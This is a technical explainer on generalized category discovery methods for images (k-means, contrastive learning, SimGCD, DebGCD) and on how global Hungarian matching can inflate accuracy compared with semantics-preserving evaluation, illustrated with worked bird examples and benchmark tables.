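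Training adjusts the network and the centres to bring $p$ closer to $q$. The program recomputes $q$ after each pass through the data, so the assignments sharpen gradually. Minimising the distance from each vector to its nearest centre would not work, because the network could immediately collapse the vectors onto the centres and make the initial k-means groups permanent. At the end, the program assigns each image to its most probable group.

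On the five unlabelled CIFAR-10 classes, k-means on the label-trained network's vectors reached 65.5 percent accuracy. Sharpening raised this to 74.9 percent, and adding a term that penalised different answers for two altered copies of the same image raised it to 87.5 percent. On ten unlabelled CIFAR-100 classes, the best version improved on k-means by less, from 66.2 to 72.8 percent. Some errors suggest which cues the network relied on. It grouped horse heads with dogs of similar pose and colour, and trucks parked by the sea with ships.

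After the first stage, training uses only unlabelled images, so the labels affect the result only through the network's starting weights. The labels help only if their classes are closely related to the new ones. Han and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet labels and reached 78.9 percent on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but had little success with photographed house numbers. The method also cannot recognise known classes. If "kingfisher" were a known class, any kingfishers in the unlabelled pool would still get an anonymous group number, like every other bird.

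### Contrastive learning followed by k-means

To sort pools that mix known and novel classes, Vaze and colleagues first adapted two earlier discovery methods, giving each a single classifier head that covered all the classes. One of these, RankStats+, reached 77.6 percent on the known classes of CIFAR-100 but only 19.3 percent on the novel ones, where k-means on unmodified DINO vectors reached 50.8 percent. Vaze and colleagues blamed the heads, which start from random weights and learn the novel classes from noisy pseudo-labels. Their own baseline therefore improves the vectors and then clusters them, without a classifier head.

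The vectors come from a DINO vision transformer, of which only the last block changes during training. For each image in a batch, the program makes two randomly altered copies. A small additional network, used only during training, turns their vectors into $z_i$ and $z_i'$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^u_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i' / \tau)}{\sum_{n \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_n / \tau)}$$

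The sum covers all the other copies in the batch, including $z_i'$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when the two copies of an image are much more similar to each other than to the other copies in the batch.

This loss uses no labels and applies to every image, but it also separates images of the same class. A batch of 128 images gives 256 copies, two per image. At a temperature of 0.07, the loss for one copy is about 0.01 if its similarity is 0.9 to the other copy of the same image and 0.2 to the remaining 254. If four of those 254 show the same species and have a similarity of 0.8, the loss rises to 0.68, and training pushes those four away.

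For labelled images, a supervised contrastive loss counteracts this by treating all images with the same label as copies of one another:

$$\mathcal{L}^s_i = -\frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{q \in N(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_q / \tau)}{\sum_{n \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_n / \tau)}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same label as image $i$. The total loss weights the unsupervised term by 0.65 and the supervised term by 0.35. Neither term explicitly pulls together two images of the same novel class. They stay close only if their pretrained vectors were already similar, or if the distinctions learned from the known classes also apply to them. Vaze and colleagues found some evidence of such transfer. After training on birds, different parts of the transformer focused on the beak, the head or the belly, in both novel and known species.

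The last step is a constrained version of k-means. The program places one centre at the mean of each labelled class and picks an unlabelled image as the starting centre for each new class. In every round, labelled images stay with their class, while unlabelled images join the nearest centre.

In a simple example, six bird pictures are represented by two-dimensional vectors of length 1, so an angle describes each one. Two labelled kingfishers lie at −5° and 5°, an unlabelled kingfisher at 0°, and three unlabelled herons at 60°, 70° and 80°. The user asks for two groups. The kingfisher centre starts at 0°. The rule for choosing further centres favours distant points, so it might pick the heron at 80°. The other two herons are closer to this new centre than to the kingfisher centre, so they join its group, and the centre moves to 70°. Another round changes nothing, so the herons end up in their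 own group even though no picture was labelled as a heron.

Vaze and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributed on CIFAR-100, shown here as percentage accuracy:

| Version | Known classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means on untouched DINO vectors | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| With the unsupervised loss only | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| With the supervised loss only | 72.2 | 35.0 |
| With both losses | 78.3 | 56.6 |
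| With both losses and constrained k-means | 76.2 | 66.5 |

Training on the labels alone left the known classes better organised but the novel ones worse. Training with both losses improved on the starting point for novel classes, though the known classes gained far more. Constrained k-means then raised the score on novel classes by almost 10 points and lowered it on known ones by 2, a drop that Vaze and colleagues attribute to the way the scoring pairs groups with classes.

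The design's clustering step comes too late to improve the vectors, and it is slow. Sorting the unlabelled images of Herbarium 19 took two and a half hours, compared with three and a half minutes for SimGCD.

### SimGCD and its spare outputs

Wen, Zhao and Qi (2022), in *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery*, disputed that classifier heads were to blame. In one experiment they trained a head with the true labels of all images, including those of the novel classes. Letting the classifier reshape the backbone's vectors helped with these labels, whereas it could do harm when the pseudo-labels were poor. They concluded that unreliable pseudo-labels were the problem, and designed SimGCD to produce better ones.

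SimGCD keeps the two contrastive losses and adds a head with $K$ prototypes, one for each known or novel class. A prototype is a vector $c_k$ of the same length as the backbone's vector $h_i$ for image $i$. The probability of class $k$ depends on the angle between the two:

$$p_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau_s}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert} \cdot \frac{c_k}{\lVert c_k \rVert}\right)}{\sum_{k'} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau_s}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert} \cdot \frac{c_{k'}}{\lVert c_{k'} \rVert}\right)}$$

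According to *ProtoGCD* (2025), the prototype head is essentially an ordinary classifier layer with normalised vectors and no bias term. The prototypes start at random positions. Training the head on labelled images in the usual way moves the prototypes of the known classes towards their images.

SimGCD also trains on all images, labelled or not, through self-distillation. The network computes class probabilities for two altered copies of an image, and its prediction for one copy becomes the training target for the other. The target uses a lower temperature $\tau_t$ than the prediction, which concentrates more of its probability on the most likely classes. Unlike FixMatch, SimGCD has no confidence threshold and keeps the target as a set of probabilities, so an image to which the network assigns 60 percent heron and 40 percent stork still contributes to training.

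Self-distillation alone could succeed by putting everything into a few classes. SimGCD therefore rewards even use of the outputs. It averages the predictions over a batch $B$ and computes the entropy of the average:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{2|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (p_i + p_i'), \qquad H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}^{(k)} \log \bar{p}^{(k)}$$

The entropy $H(\bar{p})$ is 0 when all predictions go to one output with full confidence and $\log K$ when the $K$ outputs receive equal shares. Training subtracts $\varepsilon H(\bar{p})$ from the loss, so a larger $\varepsilon$ rewards high entropy more strongly. The class concentration index that Chen and colleagues used to detect absorption equals $\log K - H(\bar{p})$, so SimGCD directly penalises the quantity that rose when house numbers entered FixMatch's pool. In *SpectralGCD*, Caselli, Mistretta and colleagues (2026) say the term is meant to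 make the model use the full classifier instead of considering only the known classes.

The model assigns each image to its most probable class. Wen and colleagues started with Vaze and colleagues' representation and an older pseudo-labelling scheme, then changed one part at a time. Replacing that scheme with self-distillation raised accuracy on the novel classes by 26 points on CIFAR-100 and 13 on CUB. Letting the classifier reshape the vectors added about 15 more points on CIFAR-100 but much less on CUB. They suspect the gain on CUB was smaller because features learned from some bird species transfer poorly to others and the dataset has too few images.

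### How the spare output fills up

The six birds from the earlier example show how the even-use term works. SimGCD now has two prototypes. The labels have placed the kingfisher prototype at 0°, and the spare one happens to start at 170°, so all six birds are closer to the kingfisher prototype. With $\tau_s = 0.1$, the heron at 80° has a 15 percent probability of belonging to the spare class, the one at 70° has 0.6 percent, and the others have almost none.

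Self-distillation makes this worse. If we ignore the differences between altered copies and set the target temperature to 0.07, where Wen and colleagues start it, the heron at 80° has a target probability of only 8 percent for the spare class. Training lowers the heron's probability for that class and pushes the spare prototype further away. If nothing counteracted this, the model would end up classifying all the herons as kingfishers.

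The even-use term has the opposite effect. The spare output receives 2.6 percent of the average probability, so the entropy is 0.12, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two outputs. The easiest way to raise the entropy is to change the least settled prediction, which is the one for the heron at 80°. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the pull on this heron is about six times as strong as the push from self-distillation, so the spare prototype moves towards it.

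When the prototype reaches 130°, the herons at 70° and 80° are closer to it than to the kingfishers, so self-distillation now strengthens their membership in the new class. The heron at 60° has only a 17 percent probability of belonging to that class. Self-distillation would return it to the kingfishers, but the even-use term is slightly stronger and keeps pulling it toward the new class. Once the prototype is at 75°, each of the three herons has about a 99 percent probability of belonging to the new class.

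In this example, the even-use term started the new group and self-distillation consolidated it. Neither contains any information about herons. The group matches the species because the backbone had already placed the three herons close together, there was exactly one spare output, and the two species had the same number of pictures.

### Assumptions built into the groups

The even-use term favours groups of equal size, whatever the data contain. With five kingfishers and one heron, the correct division has an entropy of 0.45, while an incorrect division into two groups of three has 0.69. On its own, the term would therefore move two kingfishers into the heron's group. The labels and the similarity between the kingfishers counteract this, and the result depends on $\varepsilon$.

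The assumption that classes are similar in size is roughly true of most benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and CUB. It is false for Herbarium 19, whose species have very uneven numbers of examples. SimGCD still reached 36.4 percent on the novel species there, compared with 27.0 percent for the 2022 baseline, so the method can evidently work even when the assumption is wrong. K-means is not neutral about class size either, since Wen and colleagues found that it produced very uneven groups from the same vectors and did worst on the smallest classes.

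The designers also choose the number of outputs in advance. With three outputs for three kingfishers and three herons, the correct division leaves one output empty and has an entropy of 0.69. Splitting the herons into a pair and a single bird raises the entropy to 1.01, so the term rewards dividing one species into two. With too few outputs, two real species have to share one. Constrained k-means also returns a fixed number of groups, so it will split a pool of kingfishers in two if it is set to find two groups.

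SimGCD can use fewer classes than it has outputs. Wen and colleagues varied the number of outputs and found that too few severely limited the discovery of novel classes, while too many did less harm on everyday objects and sometimes helped. The network left many of the surplus prototypes nearly unused, so the number in use stayed close to the true number of classes. This is surprising because the even-use term rewards using all of them. Presumably self-distillation and the similarity between images of one class keep the network from splitting a compact group. The number of outputs then acts more like an upper limit, though experimenters still have to choose or estimate it.

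Pretraining also biases how the model sorts examples. *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) attributes some of SimGCD's errors to the pretrained backbone's preference for certain visual patterns. If the backbone had grouped the birds by background instead of species, the same training would have produced an equally well-defined class of birds standing in water.

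### Why predictions drift towards known classes

Wen and colleagues sorted the errors of earlier methods by type. The methods assigned many images of novel classes to known classes, an error Wen and colleagues call "False Old". UNO+, the other method that Vaze and colleagues had adapted, made this error especially often, but the 2022 baseline made it too, even though it has no classifier head. The methods also often confused novel classes with one another.

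The main reason is probably the difference in training signals. Known classes receive correct labels from the first step, so their prototypes soon reach useful positions. But a novel class depends on the model's own predictions, which are poor at first. The model is therefore likely to start by putting a heron that looks a little like a kingfisher in the kingfisher class, and self-distillation then reinforces the mistake. The supervised contrastive loss makes this worse by focusing the representation on differences between known classes.

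The even-use term reduces the drift but cannot eliminate it, because it constrains only the average prediction. If the model swaps its predictions for a kingfisher and a heron, both are wrong but the average stays the same. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the term made the model less likely to mistake known classes for novel ones, and novel classes for known ones, but weighting it too heavily could make novel classes harder to recognise.

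During SimGCD's training, accuracy on known classes peaked early, then slowly declined as accuracy on novel classes rose. Vaze and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained the older methods for longer. They chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on a validation set that contained only known classes. This may have favoured versions from before the new groups had fully formed, but checking this directly would have required labels for the novel classes.

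DebGCD, published in 2025, adds two parts to SimGCD to counter the drift. He and colleagues describe them in their survey as an additional classifier trained with hard pseudo-labels, which assign each image a single class, and a detector that judges whether an image belongs to a known class. The detector uses a separate set of vectors. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reuse the detector in *Relational Retrieval* and describe it as one yes-or-no classifier for each known class, as in OpenMatch.

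### Progress on the benchmarks

He and colleagues compared methods using the DINO backbone, and tested some of them with CLIP and DINOv2 as well. DINOv2 is a stronger successor to DINO that also needs no labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unlabelled images. All the figures use global matching, which may re-pair even the outputs for known classes and so can hide errors in naming them.

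| Backbone | Method | CIFAR-100, known | CIFAR-100, novel | CUB, known | CUB, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 2022 baseline | 76.2 | 66.5 | 56.6 | 48.7 |
| DINO | SimGCD | 81.2 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 57.7 |
| DINO | DebGCD | 84.6 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2022 baseline | 84.5 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| DINOv2 | SimGCD | 89.2 | 87.2 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 | DebGCD | 90.9 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.8 |
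| CLIP | 2022 baseline | 79.8 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 53.8 |
| CLIP | SimGCD | 85.0 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 69.4 |

With DINO, each method did better than its predecessor on both known and novel classes. Even DebGCD, though, scores about 8 points lower on the novel bird species than on the known ones.

For birds, the backbone matters more than the method. Replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised the 2022 baseline by 23.6 points on novel species, while switching from that baseline to DebGCD with the original backbone gained 14.8. With DINOv2, the old baseline beats SimGCD on novel species. On CIFAR-100, the method matters more, with the better method adding 13.4 points and the new backbone 3.4. It is unclear how much of the gain on birds comes from better vision in general and how much from pretraining on more pictures of the same species.

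CLIP improves SimGCD's results on birds but does worse than DINO on the novel classes of CIFAR-100. CLIP may have memorised some of the benchmark material, so He and colleagues recommend also testing it on data outside its training set.

The survey's highest result for novel birds is 93.4 percent, from a method called HypCD used with DINOv2. HypCD places the vectors in a curved space that suits hierarchies, such as species branching off from broader groups. Clustering methods have caught up with classifier heads on several datasets, and He and colleagues doubt that either approach is best everywhere.

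### Relations to known classes and concepts from text

Several methods from 2026 use the known classes as reference points. Xu and colleagues give each image a profile of its similarity to every known-class prototype. A heron might be fairly similar to a stork, less similar to a gull and very unlike a kingfisher. Another heron should have roughly the same profile even if the model has no heron class, so training brings together the profiles of similar images that probably belong to new classes. This only works if the known classes differ in ways that matter for the new ones; otherwise, two new species could have the same profile.

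The reported gains over DebGCD are small, with accuracy on novel classes rising from 79.9 to 81.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 63.5 to 64.8 percent on CUB. In *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) train recognition and discovery on separate parts of the representation because the two objectives can conflict. This raised SimGCD's accuracy on novel bird classes from 57.7 to 60.9 percent, but DebGCD's only from 63.5 to 63.8 percent.

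Text can also help a model tell classes apart. *GET* (2024) argues that SimGCD has trouble with similar-looking classes because it relies on images alone. In *Learning Like Humans*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a module to produce a text vector for an unlabelled image by analogy with known images and their class names. During training, they hide the names of some known classes and have the module reconstruct the corresponding text vectors. The model then clusters or classifies each image using a blend of its image vector and the generated text vector. Adding the module to SimGCD with CLIP raised accuracy on novel classes from 75.2 to 84.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 66.5 to 72.3 percent on CUB.

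Their figure of 66.5 percent for unmodified SimGCD on novel birds is almost 3 points below the survey's, although both used CLIP. Differences of this size between implementations make one-point improvements hard to interpret. The gains from text are larger and so more convincing. They also appeared on Herbarium 19, where accuracy on novel species rose from 39.9 to 43.1 percent. CLIP can name almost none of those plants by itself, so memorised species names probably don't explain that gain.

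Caselli and colleagues replace each image's vector with a list of scores for how similar the image is to concepts from a large dictionary. A photo of a sparrow scores high on "bird" and "wings" and low on "car". The program keeps the concepts whose scores vary informatively across the collection and trains a SimGCD-style classifier on them. In their comparison, concept scores worked better than ordinary image vectors for novel classes but slightly worse for known ones. They suggest that explicit concepts make the classifier less dependent on irrelevant cues such as backgrounds. The method also assumes that the dictionary can describe the differences between classes, so the model will presumably struggle to separate classes when no combination of entries captures how they differ.

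### Text, video and crowded scenes

The same designs work on other kinds of data once a suitable backbone has turned each item into a vector. For text, most of the methods that He and colleagues list use the language model BERT, followed by k-means or a classifier. One of them, DPN, pairs the prototypes of known categories with groups in the unlabelled text so it can learn known and novel categories separately. Another starts from broad labelled categories and looks for novel, finer ones within them.

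Video has received less attention. The survey lists one method, NEV, for discovering new kinds of human action. NEV also regularises the entropy of the predictions, and it trains the network to give similar vectors to the same action filmed from different viewpoints. Without this training, a model could easily group videos by camera angle rather than by action.

Most of the image methods also assume that each picture has one main subject. A photograph of a heron and a kingfisher has no correct group in any of the three designs, and He and colleagues regard sorting such scenes as a largely unsolved problem. Some methods first locate the objects and then cluster them, but they have to decide which objects should have a category.

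## How the groups are scored and what the score hides

Clustering accuracy matches groups to true classes in whichever way gives the most correct answers. This is reasonable when the group numbers are arbitrary. But in many current models, training has already tied outputs to known classes, and the matching can then count errors as correct.

### Finding the best pairing

Suppose k-means sorts unlabelled bird photographs into three groups, with these numbers of pictures in each:

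| | Kingfishers | Herons | Gulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 27 | 5 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 7 | 35 |

Taking the largest counts first would pair group 3 with gulls and group 1 with kingfishers. That leaves herons for group 2, and the total is 35 + 30 + 5 = 70 correct answers. Pairing group 1 with herons and group 2 with kingfishers gives 28 + 27 + 35 = 90. With three groups, all six pairings are easy to check, but 200 groups and 200 species allow almost $10^{375}$.

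The Hungarian algorithm avoids this search by assigning a value to every group and every class. The values of a group and a class must add up to at least the number of pictures they share, so no pairing can have more correct answers than the sum of all the values. The algorithm starts by giving each group its largest count (30, 27 and 35) and each class 0, for a sum of 92. It may pair a group with a class only if their values add up to exactly the number of pictures they share. At first, groups 1 and 2 can both be paired only with kingfishers. The algorithm therefore lowers the values of these two groups by 2 each and raises the value of kingfishers by 2. Group 1 can now also be paired with herons, since 28 + 0 equals the number of pictures they share, and the sum of the values falls to 90. Each group can now have its own class, with 90 correct answers in total. This equals the sum of the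 values, so no other pairing can do better.

### One matching or two

Earlier work on novel class discovery often ran the matching algorithm twice, once on images from known classes and once on images from novel ones. Vaze and colleagues found this in public code and objected that one group can then count for two classes. If a model puts every kingfisher (a known class) and every heron (a novel one) into a single group, the first run pairs that group with kingfishers and the second pairs it with herons, so accuracy is 100 percent in both.

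This is why they match only once, although it made part of their method look worse. Constrained k-means lowered accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100 with a single matching, but improved it on both known and novel classes with two separate matchings.

He and colleagues describe the single global matching as the most common protocol for generalized category discovery. *PACO* (2026), which deals with images arriving in a stream, calls it "strict" and uses it as the main score. This matching is stricter than two separate matchings, but it can still pair any output with any class.

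### Outputs that already have a name

In SimGCD, training on labelled kingfishers ties one output to kingfishers, so a heron assigned to that output is misclassified as a kingfisher. Only the spare outputs are interchangeable.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with one known class and one novel class, which could be kingfishers and herons:

| Model's output | True kingfishers | True herons |
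|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher | 7 | 46 |
| Spare output | 44 | 5 |

If the outputs keep their meanings, 7 + 5 = 12 predictions are correct. Global matching pairs the kingfisher output with herons and the spare output with kingfishers, which raises the count to 46 + 44 = 90. The 46 herons count as discovered although the model classified them as kingfishers, and the 44 kingfishers count as recognised although the model put them in a new group. Wang and colleagues call this *semantic mismapping*, which they define as pairing a known-class output with any class other than its own.

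Roy, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already pointed out, in *Class-incremental Novel Class Discovery*, that a classifier could mistake all known classes for novel ones, and all novel classes for known ones, and still score 100 percent. In *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023) trained a classifier without the term that rewards even use of the outputs and without normalising the prototypes to equal length. The prototypes of the novel classes became so short, and their scores so low, that the model assigned every image to a known class. Global matching still gave it an accuracy above zero on the novel classes.

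They kept the standard score but considered overall accuracy the most important figure, because the separate figures for known and novel classes depend on which pairing the algorithm selects. But overall accuracy can mislead too, since the swap in the kingfisher example raises it from 12 to 88 percent.

### When reassignment raises the score

A reassignment can involve more than two classes. The kingfisher output might go to herons, the heron output to gulls and the gull output to kingfishers. Any reassignment breaks down into cycles like this one, and Wang and colleagues prove when a cycle raises the score.

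They start from the best pairing that leaves the known-class outputs in place. Number the classes in a cycle from 1 to $k$, and give the output paired with each class the same number. The cycle moves output 1 to class 2, output 2 to class 3 and so on, until output $k$ goes to class 1. If $n_{i,j}$ is the number of images of class $j$ that the model assigns to output $i$, the cycle's margin is

$$m = (n_{1,1} + n_{2,2} + \dots + n_{k,k}) - (n_{1,2} + n_{2,3} + \dots + n_{k,1})$$

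The margin of a cycle is the number of correct answers lost by moving the outputs minus the number gained, so a cycle raises the score exactly when its margin is negative. In the kingfisher example, the margin is (7 − 46) + (5 − 44) = −78, which matches the rise from 12 to 90. A cycle that contains only novel classes cannot raise the score, because the starting pairing is already the best for those classes. Global matching therefore gives a higher score than the fixed names if and only if some cycle that includes a known class has a negative margin.

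The score uses whichever assignment of names gives the most correct answers in total, so an output can be renamed even if most of its pictures match its original name. Suppose the output named "kingfisher" contains 20 kingfishers and 15 herons, and a spare output, named "heron", contains 30 kingfishers and 10 herons. Keeping the names gives 30 correct answers (20 + 10), and swapping them gives 45 (15 + 30).

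Global matching is especially likely to mis-score small known classes. Suppose a known species has only five unlabelled pictures, and the model classifies them all correctly but also puts 40 pictures of a novel species in the same output. If a spare output is empty, global matching assigns the known species' output to the novel species, so the score counts the 40 errors as correct and the five correct answers as errors.

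### Keeping the known names fixed

Wang and colleagues propose *semantics-preserving evaluation*, which keeps the known-class outputs fixed and uses the Hungarian algorithm only to pair the spare outputs with the novel classes:

$$p(g) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } g \text{ is the output for known class } c \\ p^*(g) & \text{if } g \text{ is a spare output} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the class paired with output $g$, and $p^*$ is the best one-to-one pairing of spare outputs with novel classes. A novel-class image assigned to a known-class output always counts as an error, and so does a known-class image assigned to a spare output. If the number of novel classes is an estimate, any surplus outputs or classes stay unmatched.

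Roy and colleagues had used a similar rule, but they fixed the pairing on training data that contained only novel classes. Their procedure therefore did not cover a pool that mixes known and novel classes.

Global matching never gives a lower overall accuracy than semantics-preserving evaluation, because it uses the best pairing from a larger set that includes all those with the fixed names. Accuracy on the known or novel classes alone can be higher or lower.

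### The same predictions under two scores

Wang and colleagues scored seven combinations of method and backbone both ways. Four used DINO: SimGCD, ProtoGCD, LegoGCD (which adds terms to SimGCD that protect the known classes) and SimGCD-BIA (which spreads the vectors more evenly across directions). The other three used CLIP: SimGCD, GET and GET-TAR (a version of GET that makes more use of local details). Both scores in each pair came from the same predictions, so any difference between them is due to the scoring.

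The table shows how many percentage points higher scores were under global matching than under semantics-preserving evaluation. Stanford Cars has 196 types of car, FGVC-Aircraft has 100 aircraft variants, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes of all kinds. The ImageNet-1K ranges cover only three combinations.

| Dataset | Gap on novel classes | Gap on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0 | 0 |
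| CIFAR-100 | 0 to 2.07 | 0 to 0.12 |
| CUB | −0.30 to 1.97 | 0.03 to 0.71 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 0.18 to 2.99 | 0.10 to 1.14 |
| Stanford Cars | 1.62 to 12.29 | 0.40 to 3.97 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5.19 to 7.36 | 1.41 to 2.23 |
| Herbarium 19 | 17.40 to 25.63 | 7.90 to 12.13 |

On Stanford Cars, only GET-TAR had a gap of more than 5 points on the novel classes. Wang and colleagues associate large gaps with fine-grained datasets, whose classes look alike. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 200 bird species in CUB also look alike, yet the gaps there are smaller than on ImageNet-1K. Herbarium 19 has more than three times as many classes as CUB and very uneven numbers of images per class. Either could contribute, but the comparison does not separate these causes.

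On Herbarium 19, the choice of score also changes the ranking. The table gives percentage accuracy, with ranks on the novel species in brackets.

| Method and backbone | Novel, global matching | Novel, names fixed | Known, global matching | Known, names fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET, CLIP | 41.11 (1) | 17.10 (4) | 63.75 | 78.52 |
| SimGCD, CLIP | 38.26 (2) | 12.63 (7) | 64.39 | 77.34 |
| GET-TAR, CLIP | 37.77 (3) | 16.46 (5) | 65.08 | 78.59 |
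| LegoGCD, DINO | 37.48 (4) | 17.98 (2) | 58.47 | 69.02 |
| SimGCD, DINO | 36.72 (5) | 17.66 (3) | 57.47 | 67.09 |
| ProtoGCD, DINO | 35.92 (6) | 18.52 (1) | 58.28 | 68.04 |
| SimGCD-BIA, DINO | 35.65 (7) | 16.34 (6) | 55.30 | 65.47 |

SimGCD with CLIP falls from second place to last, and ProtoGCD rises from sixth to first. With the names fixed, however, the top six are within 2.2 points of one another, so their exact order may not mean much. GET has the highest overall accuracy under both scores.

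In every row, accuracy on the known species is higher when the names are fixed, so global matching had understated it. For SimGCD with CLIP, global matching counts about 4,225 more novel-class images as correct than fixing the names does, and about 1,150 fewer known-class images. This is a net increase of 3,076 images, or 12.13 percent of the pool.

Global matching produces this difference by reassigning 123 of the 341 known-class outputs, 119 to novel species and 4 to other known species. All these changes fall into only three cycles, so many outputs belong to long chains rather than simple swaps. On CUB, with the same method and backbone, global matching reassigns only four outputs, and the net difference is 10 images. Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the cycle margins match the accuracy gaps exactly. They present this match as empirical support for the theorem, but it only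 confirms that they did the calculation correctly.

These results also weaken the evidence that SimGCD does well on Herbarium 19 despite its tendency to form groups of equal size. With DINO, its accuracy on the novel species falls by more than half when the outputs trained on known species must keep those species' names during scoring.

### Good groups under the wrong names

A model can get a low corrected score even if it can tell the novel species apart. In the example with 102 birds, the model put 46 of the 51 herons together, but in the kingfisher output. Global matching gives credit for this grouping, while semantics-preserving evaluation treats all 46 as errors. If the model had scattered the herons across ten outputs, no pairing could have given a high score. So the 25.63 points that SimGCD with CLIP loses on Herbarium 19 partly reflect an ability to group plants, but under the names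 of known species.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the models' vectors. They plotted ten novel species from Herbarium 19 for GET and GET-TAR, whose corrected accuracy on novel species was only about 17 percent. Several of the species formed compact, distinct clusters. The plots show that good clusters can coexist with a low corrected score, but not how common this is, because they compress the vectors into two dimensions and cover ten selected species out of 342.

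Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. An ornithologist has to look at an unnamed group to identify it, and would soon recognise herons. The ornithologist has less reason to check the pictures labelled "kingfisher", and so could miss herons among them. Global matching can fix the wrong name only because the experimenter has the true labels. But the corrected score alone would be too pessimistic for someone who wants to know whether the model's representation separates herons from kingfishers.

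### Training the model to use its spare outputs

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors by adding two losses to existing classifiers. The *region-balance loss* controls how much probability goes to the known classes as a whole. For each unlabelled image, the program adds up the probabilities of all known-class outputs and, separately, those of all spare outputs. It averages the two sums over a batch to get $\bar{q}_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{q}_{\text{new}}$, and computes

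$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RB}} = -p_{\text{old}} \log \bar{q}_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} \log \bar{q}_{\text{new}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the estimated shares of known-class and novel-class images in the pool. The loss is smallest when the averages equal these shares. On Herbarium 19, $p_{\text{old}}$ is 0.35, so the loss discourages the model from giving much more than a third of the total probability to known species. The experiments allowed deviations of up to 5 percentage points because the mix varies between batches. Unlike SimGCD's even-use term, this loss does not affect how the probability is divided among the known classes or among the novel ones.

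The *novel-diversity loss* pushes the prototypes of the novel classes apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ND}} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)} \sum_{u < v} \cos^2 \theta_{uv}$$

$C$ is the number of novel classes, and $\theta_{uv}$ is the angle between the prototypes of novel outputs $u$ and $v$. The loss is zero when all these prototypes are at right angles to one another.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on Herbarium 19 before and after adding both losses, with the known names fixed.

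| Method and backbone | Novel species | Known species | All species |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD, CLIP | 12.63 → 43.56 | 77.34 → 57.90 | 35.27 → 48.58 |
| GET, CLIP | 17.10 → 43.86 | 78.52 → 63.08 | 38.59 → 50.58 |
| GET-TAR, CLIP | 16.46 → 44.80 | 78.59 → 67.45 | 38.20 → 52.72 |
| SimGCD, DINO | 17.66 → 39.83 | 67.09 → 48.57 | 34.95 → 42.89 |
| ProtoGCD, DINO | 18.52 → 31.12 | 68.04 → 60.97 | 35.84 → 41.56 |
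| LegoGCD, DINO | 17.98 → 18.80 | 69.02 → 69.49 | 35.83 → 36.53 |
| SimGCD-BIA, DINO | 16.34 → 17.28 | 65.47 → 65.37 | 33.53 → 34.10 |

For SimGCD with CLIP, the losses produce about 5,100 more correct answers on novel species and about 1,720 fewer on known ones. That is a good trade for someone looking for new species, but not for someone who mainly needs reliable names for known species. Under global matching, accuracy on novel species rises only from 38.26 to 44.96 percent, so most of the corrected gain probably comes from moving existing groups out of the known-class outputs rather than from forming better groups. The losses changed very little for LegoGCD and SimGCD-BIA.

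The repair also uses information that may be unavailable in practice. To calculate $p_{\text{old}}$, Wang and colleagues used the true fraction of known-class images that had labels, which is one half in this benchmark. When they estimated the fraction from the data, they got 0.36, which made $p_{\text{old}}$ 0.63 instead of 0.35. SimGCD with CLIP then reached 32.72 percent on novel species and 70.74 percent on known ones, which was still much better overall than without the added losses.

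A deliberately wrong fraction of 0.40 gave 50.30 percent accuracy on all species, more than the true fraction did. At 0.70, accuracy on known species fell to 37.89 percent, while accuracy on novel species reached only 45.37 percent. The setting therefore partly controls the trade-off between accuracy on known classes and accuracy on novel ones.

Across the four fine-grained datasets, the losses improved novel-class accuracy under both scores in 23 of 28 cases. One exception was ProtoGCD on FGVC-Aircraft, which lost 5.27 points with the names fixed. On ImageNet-1K, the novel-class accuracy of SimGCD with DINO rose from 39.58 to 42.60 percent, but global matching still overstated that accuracy by 6.74 points, down from 7.36.

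Wang and colleagues also prove that the two scores give the same overall accuracy if the losses and several other error terms are small enough. But the proof requires an error rate no higher than half the combined share of two of the smallest classes. On CUB that limit is about 0.3 percent, while their best model gets almost a quarter of the images wrong. The theorem helps explain why the losses might reduce the gap, but it offers no practical guarantee for models like these.

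### Where global matching remains appropriate

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that global matching is still the right score when all the groups are interchangeable. This is true of plain k-means, where no cluster is assigned in advance to a class such as kingfishers. But constrained k-means uses labelled images to tie some clusters to known classes. For such methods, Wang and colleagues use the labelled images to pair clusters with known classes, then keep those pairs fixed when they score the unlabelled images.

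In a test on SelEx, a clustering method, combined with BIA, global matching overstated accuracy on novel classes by 0.30 to 2.75 points across five datasets, including 1.93 points on Herbarium 19. The fixed cluster names are less certain on Herbarium 19, because only 82.93 percent of the labelled images were in the cluster paired with their species.

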